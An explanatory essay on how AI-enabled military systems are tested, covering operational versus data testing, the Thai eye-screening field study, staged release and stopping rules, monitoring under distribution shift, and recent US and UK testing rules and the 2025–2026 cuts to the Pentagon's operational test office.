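A data test feeds recorded inputs to a model and scores its answers. An operational test has representative users try the whole system in realistic conditions to measure whether it can accomplish its mission. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of the study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), contrasts operational testing with developmental testing, in which engineers check a system against its contract specifications.

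### What an operational test adds

Suppose a detector flags 90% of the vehicles in recorded drone video. In the field, 95% of the video arrives in time, operators look at 80% of the alerts before the vehicle has moved on, and they accept 90% of the correct alerts they look at. If these steps are independent, the system finds 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 of the vehicles, or about 62%. The test on recorded video measured only the first factor. Improving the detector to 95% would raise the total to 65%, while getting operators to look at 95% of alerts in time would raise it to 73%.

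The usual engineering advice is to iterate on metrics because, as the think tank CNAS (2025) notes, technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with operational performance.

A field trial also includes conditions that nobody put on the list, such as ocean spray on a lens. According to the National Academies chapter, deployed models are certain to encounter conditions missing from their training data.

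Field trials are expensive, so there are usually few of them, and a few successes prove little. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) discuss the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technological maturity. A model can reach level 7, which requires demonstrating a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Tests on data can cover many more conditions, so a buyer needs them as well as field trials.

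### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease did well on archived photographs but had problems in use. In a 2019 study of archived photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, it found 97% of the cases that needed referral, while the programme's human graders found 74%.

Emma Beede and colleagues at Google then watched nurses use the system in 11 Thai clinics and published their findings in 2020. Many nurses took the photographs in rooms that were not properly dark. The system was designed to reject poor images, and in the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838, or 21%. The clinics had to refer those patients to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a day's travel and lost wages. Slow internet connections also made patients wait longer, because the clinics had to upload each image before the system could grade it.

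The safeguard worked as designed, and none of this is evidence that the model misread the images it accepted. A test on gradable photographs could not have shown how often the safeguard would be needed or what burden a refusal would place on the patient.

Google and its Thai partners later ran a larger trial at nine sites, published in 2022. Among 7,651 patients, the system found 91% of the cases that threatened sight, and specialists reading the same photographs found 85%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. The 91% is not comparable with the earlier 97%, which also counted milder disease. The first field study delayed success but did not rule it out, and the developers learned from it about lighting and bandwidth problems that more archived photographs would not have revealed.

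### Silent running, limited use and stopping rules

Developers can limit the harm from such surprises by releasing a system in stages. In the first stage, silent running, the model processes live inputs from the operational source Q, but nobody acts on its answers. The existing process continues, so a bad answer harms no one. Dutta and colleagues evaluated Epic's sepsis model this way in Massachusetts.

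Someone still has to establish the right answers. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass during a silent trial. Analysts find 800 of them, and the detector finds 650 of those 800 plus 50 that the analysts missed. Scored against the analysts, the detector appears to find 81% of vehicles and raise 50 false alarms, but those 50 are real vehicles and its true detection rate is 70%. Reviewing every disagreement would recover the 50 but not the 150 vehicles that both missed, so the estimate would still be too high, at 82% (700 out of 850). The National Academies chapter notes that some self-driving systems record data selectively when the software and the driver disagree. This saves storage but also misses errors that the two share, so testers should also check a random sample of cases in which both agreed.

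A silent trial, in which users don't see the system's alerts, cannot show how they would respond to them. Finding that out requires a limited deployment before wider use, perhaps to one unit in one region, with analysts checking a sample of the results.

Before the release starts, the team should set the limits that will stop it. Otherwise people who have invested in the system will be tempted to explain away each bad week. For example, analysts might check 50 independent vehicles a week and withdraw the detector if it misses ten or more. If the true miss rate is the promised 10%, the chance of withdrawing it in any one week is about 2.5%. If the miss rate has doubled to 20%, the chance is 56%. If it is 60%, as for a detector in snow, withdrawal is practically certain.

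Because the check is repeated, even a detector that performs as promised has a 39% chance of triggering this rule at least once over 20 weeks. A false stop is tolerable if the unit can return to its old procedure for a few days, but much less so if it has reassigned its analysts. The plan should therefore also specify who does the work while the detector is off.

### Testing a model while conditions change

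Some shifts appear only after release. The National Academies chapter *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) cites dirt building up on a sensor, slow changes in a landscape and updates to a sensor's software. The remedy depends on the cause, since a model that fails in snow needs new training images but a dirty lens needs cleaning.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in business data. It separates changes in the population from faults in the software that records it. In one example, a music service predicts which customers will cancel. Recorded listening may fall because customers are losing interest, or because a failed link between two databases has filled the activity column with zeros. The numbers look the same in both cases, but only lost interest makes customers more likely to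 cancel.

Two existing methods estimate a model's current score before the true outcomes are known. Reweighting gives more weight to old, labelled cases that resemble the new ones, which assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport matches new cases to old ones and carries over their labels, which suits a recording fault. Leest and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the true F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

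| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed database link | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works when its assumption holds, but otherwise does worse than using no method. When both kinds of change occurred, assuming no change gave the best estimate.

Their own method reproduces the shift in old data with known answers. If 60% of new records lack the customer's age, it deletes the age from old records until 60% of them lack it too. It then reweights those records to match the current mix of customers, using only fields the fault has not affected, and scores the model on them. When data were missing in the cancellation task, its accuracy estimates were off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for reweighting alone and 13.5 for assuming no change. Engineers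 can also undo one fault at a time to see which repair would help most. In one simulated week, a database link failed for many customers, but repairing it would have helped little.

The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8 of a 12-week example, when cancellations nearly doubled for reasons the recorded data did not show. Leest and colleagues simulated the faults and, in the main experiments, assumed that engineers had already identified them. They tested the method only on tabular data, so it is unproven for images. A drone team could still try the idea by blurring old labelled footage to match a worn lens and measuring how much performance falls before deciding whether to retrain.

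For this kind of monitoring, the National Academies study says that aircraft would have to record what their models received and how they behaved, and return the data in a form developers can use. Forward units often lack the bandwidth to send it. The study also says that testers should check the monitor itself by using a simulated attack to make a model fail and seeing whether the monitor detects the failure. After retraining, testers need to test the new version on the old conditions as well as the new ones, since a model retrained on snow may have become worse in the desert.

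### Why developers should not be the only testers

A developer's test data usually come from the same collection as its training data and share the same gaps, even when the developer is honest. The developer also loses money if the system fails, and it knows how many versions it tried, which the buyer often does not. An outside tester who reruns the developer's test set will reproduce its mistakes, so independence helps little unless the tester chooses the conditions and collects or controls the data.

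The National Academies chapter counts independent evaluation as part of an operational test. It also argues that the Air Force's traditional practice of finishing developmental testing before operational testing begins fails for AI, because developers have to keep retraining models as conditions change. In 2023 the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI, and one speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this." The committee's few examples of AI in major programmes, such as Maven, were added after the main system was in service.

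Continuous testing makes testers work more closely with developers, which could weaken the testers' independence. In December 2025, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still recommended involving testers from the start of a programme. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the office's 13 recommendations and partly with five. The conflict is manageable if testers help write the performance claim and specify what the system must record, but keep the test set hidden from the developers.

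US law provides for independent testing of major weapons. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, and had it report to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

### The rules

The best-known US rule, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires enough realistic developmental and operational testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to show that they work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must therefore try an opponent's best tactics as well as past ones.

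U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve most weapons that select and engage targets on their own, both before formal development and before fielding. A weapon needs approval again if changes to its algorithms, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the original approval. A large enough distribution shift is therefore grounds for a new review. The directive also requires the test office and the armed services to monitor for changes that call for more testing.

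The directive does not require the senior review for weapons that engage only targets selected by a human operator, and it does not apply at all to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons. Software that points out vehicles to an analyst would probably fall outside it, even if a strike follows. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the reviews to particular weapons.

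The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is broader because it governs operational testing of both AI-enabled and autonomous systems. For developmental testing, the Pentagon issued a guidebook on AI-enabled systems in February 2025 and another on autonomous systems that September. The difference between a manual and a guidebook matters to a buyer because, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set out what is required, while guidebooks explain how to do it.

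Britain's Ministry of Defence published its equivalent, JSP 936, in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, not only in weapons, and makes named senior officers responsible for it. It implements a 2022 policy that requires the ministry to keep reviewing a system's reliability, particularly when the system learns or moves to a new context.

American regulation of medical devices deals more directly with frequent updates. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a plan that sets out the changes it expects to make to a model, how it will test each one and what risks the changes carry. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without a new application, provided they pass the agreed tests and the device keeps its intended use. Agreeing the tests in advance makes updates faster. Such a plan would not cover replacing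 one general-purpose model with another that behaves differently in ways the plan doesn't list.

### A smaller test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E's staff cut to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. It also ended the office's contractor support, though the office could request some back after 60 days.

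Published figures for the size of the cut differ because sources counted different things. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported a staff of 94 before the order, which makes the cut about half. GAO counted authorised civilian posts, which fell 76%, from 126 to 30. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, so the number per civilian post rose from 2.1 to 5.8.

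These GAO figures appear in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth from members of Congress who want the cut reversed (U.S. Senate, 2026). GAO's own summary of *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) is more measured but supports the same conclusion. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. It also attributes the shorter list of programmes to several factors, so the staff cut does not account for all of it.

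Fast-track programmes get the least attention. The letter cites GAO's count that 15 of roughly 110 were on the office's list in February 2026, although Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of them. GAO did not single out AI, but a shortage of testers would do more harm to a recogniser that needs retesting after every retraining than to a gun that stays the same for 20 years.

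### Thirty days and the Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026) made speed the priority. He told the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to arrange deliveries from vendors so that the latest models could be in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. The strategy sets a delivery target but does not order every unit to switch to each new model within a month. It also does not specify which tests a new model must pass first.

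The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible blockers to rapid fielding. It creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board cannot abolish DOT&E's legal duties, but it could potentially waive much of the detail about how to test AI, because that detail is in directives and manuals, which are department policy. The strategy does not say whether the board can waive Directive 3000.09.

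In June, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update that directive. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth how he would manage the risks if a revision compressed testing. The memorandum, however, also calls for "rigorous" testing, standard test methods within 120 days and plans for an AI test range. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The new version may change the provisions described above.

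The public text of NSPM-11 contains no one-month deadline for deploying new models, although a classified annex was to follow. Some critics have overstated its requirements, including Kane and Chaudhry (2026), who write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that it mandates deployment in a month. The 30-day figure comes from the January strategy.

Two orders in September 2026 set more detailed rules. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes new rules for defences against drones. Officials must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and must issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Whether this is safe depends on what counts as the same use,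 since a detector cleared over desert has not been tested over jungle, even if the drones are identical.

The other order began work on an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment, and a Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority to run operational tests. Testers there would have better access to real users, but they would also belong to an organisation whose purpose is to field the systems they judge.

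### Speed against testing

The technical argument for moving fast is that no test set can fully represent a war that has not happened, which is why Maven needed retraining for Ukraine. Hegseth's strategy therefore calls for putting AI in operators' hands, gathering feedback within days and sending out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. The moral argument is that soldiers without a working defence against drones may die waiting for paperwork. Hegseth concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

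Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old process's barriers are overdue for removal, but they argue that skipping evaluation defeats the purpose of moving fast, because operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it. The special operations troops who disconnected Maven in Somalia are an example, though they later found it useful at times. A former AI chief of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency argues in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* that the Pentagon doesn't have to choose between safety and performance, and wants it to accredit each model for specific uses instead of approving it in general.

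Silent running yields representative inputs without letting a model's errors affect anyone, so the claim that only fielding yields representative data is too strong. The claim does hold for data on how operators respond to the system and how an enemy adapts to it. Evaluators could measure how much these missing data matter by recording which faults appear in silent running and which appear only in use.

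Whether delay costs more lives than it saves is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a system would save s lives a month and a test would delay it by t months. Let p be the probability that the test finds a serious fault, and h the number of lives that fault would cost before users discovered it. Ignoring the time needed for repairs, testing first saves more lives if

p · h > s · t

If the system would save two lives a month and the test takes three months, six people die who could have been saved. If a fault would kill 40 people, testing first saves more lives when the chance of finding one is above 15%. Preparing the test set before the model arrives shortens the delay. Testing on prepared data may take only hours, well within 30 days, but a trial with crews in several kinds of weather takes longer than that. Close monitoring and limited use reduce the harm a fault can do, which strengthens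 the case for early release.

Evidence could narrow the range for each of these quantities. If a military can supply only some units at first, it could choose them by lot and compare their losses and errors with those of the units still waiting, to help estimate s. It could also log how often operators overrule or switch off a model, to learn whether failures destroy trust and how long trust takes to recover. But p · h and s · t may count different people, and no data can determine how many of its own soldiers' lives a country should risk to spare civilians from a faulty system.

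The best evidence on p would be a record of how often operational tests found serious faults that developers' tests had missed. DOT&E's unclassified annual reports were a public source for such a record, but according to the letter from Congress, the Pentagon had removed all of them from the office's website by 31 July 2026.
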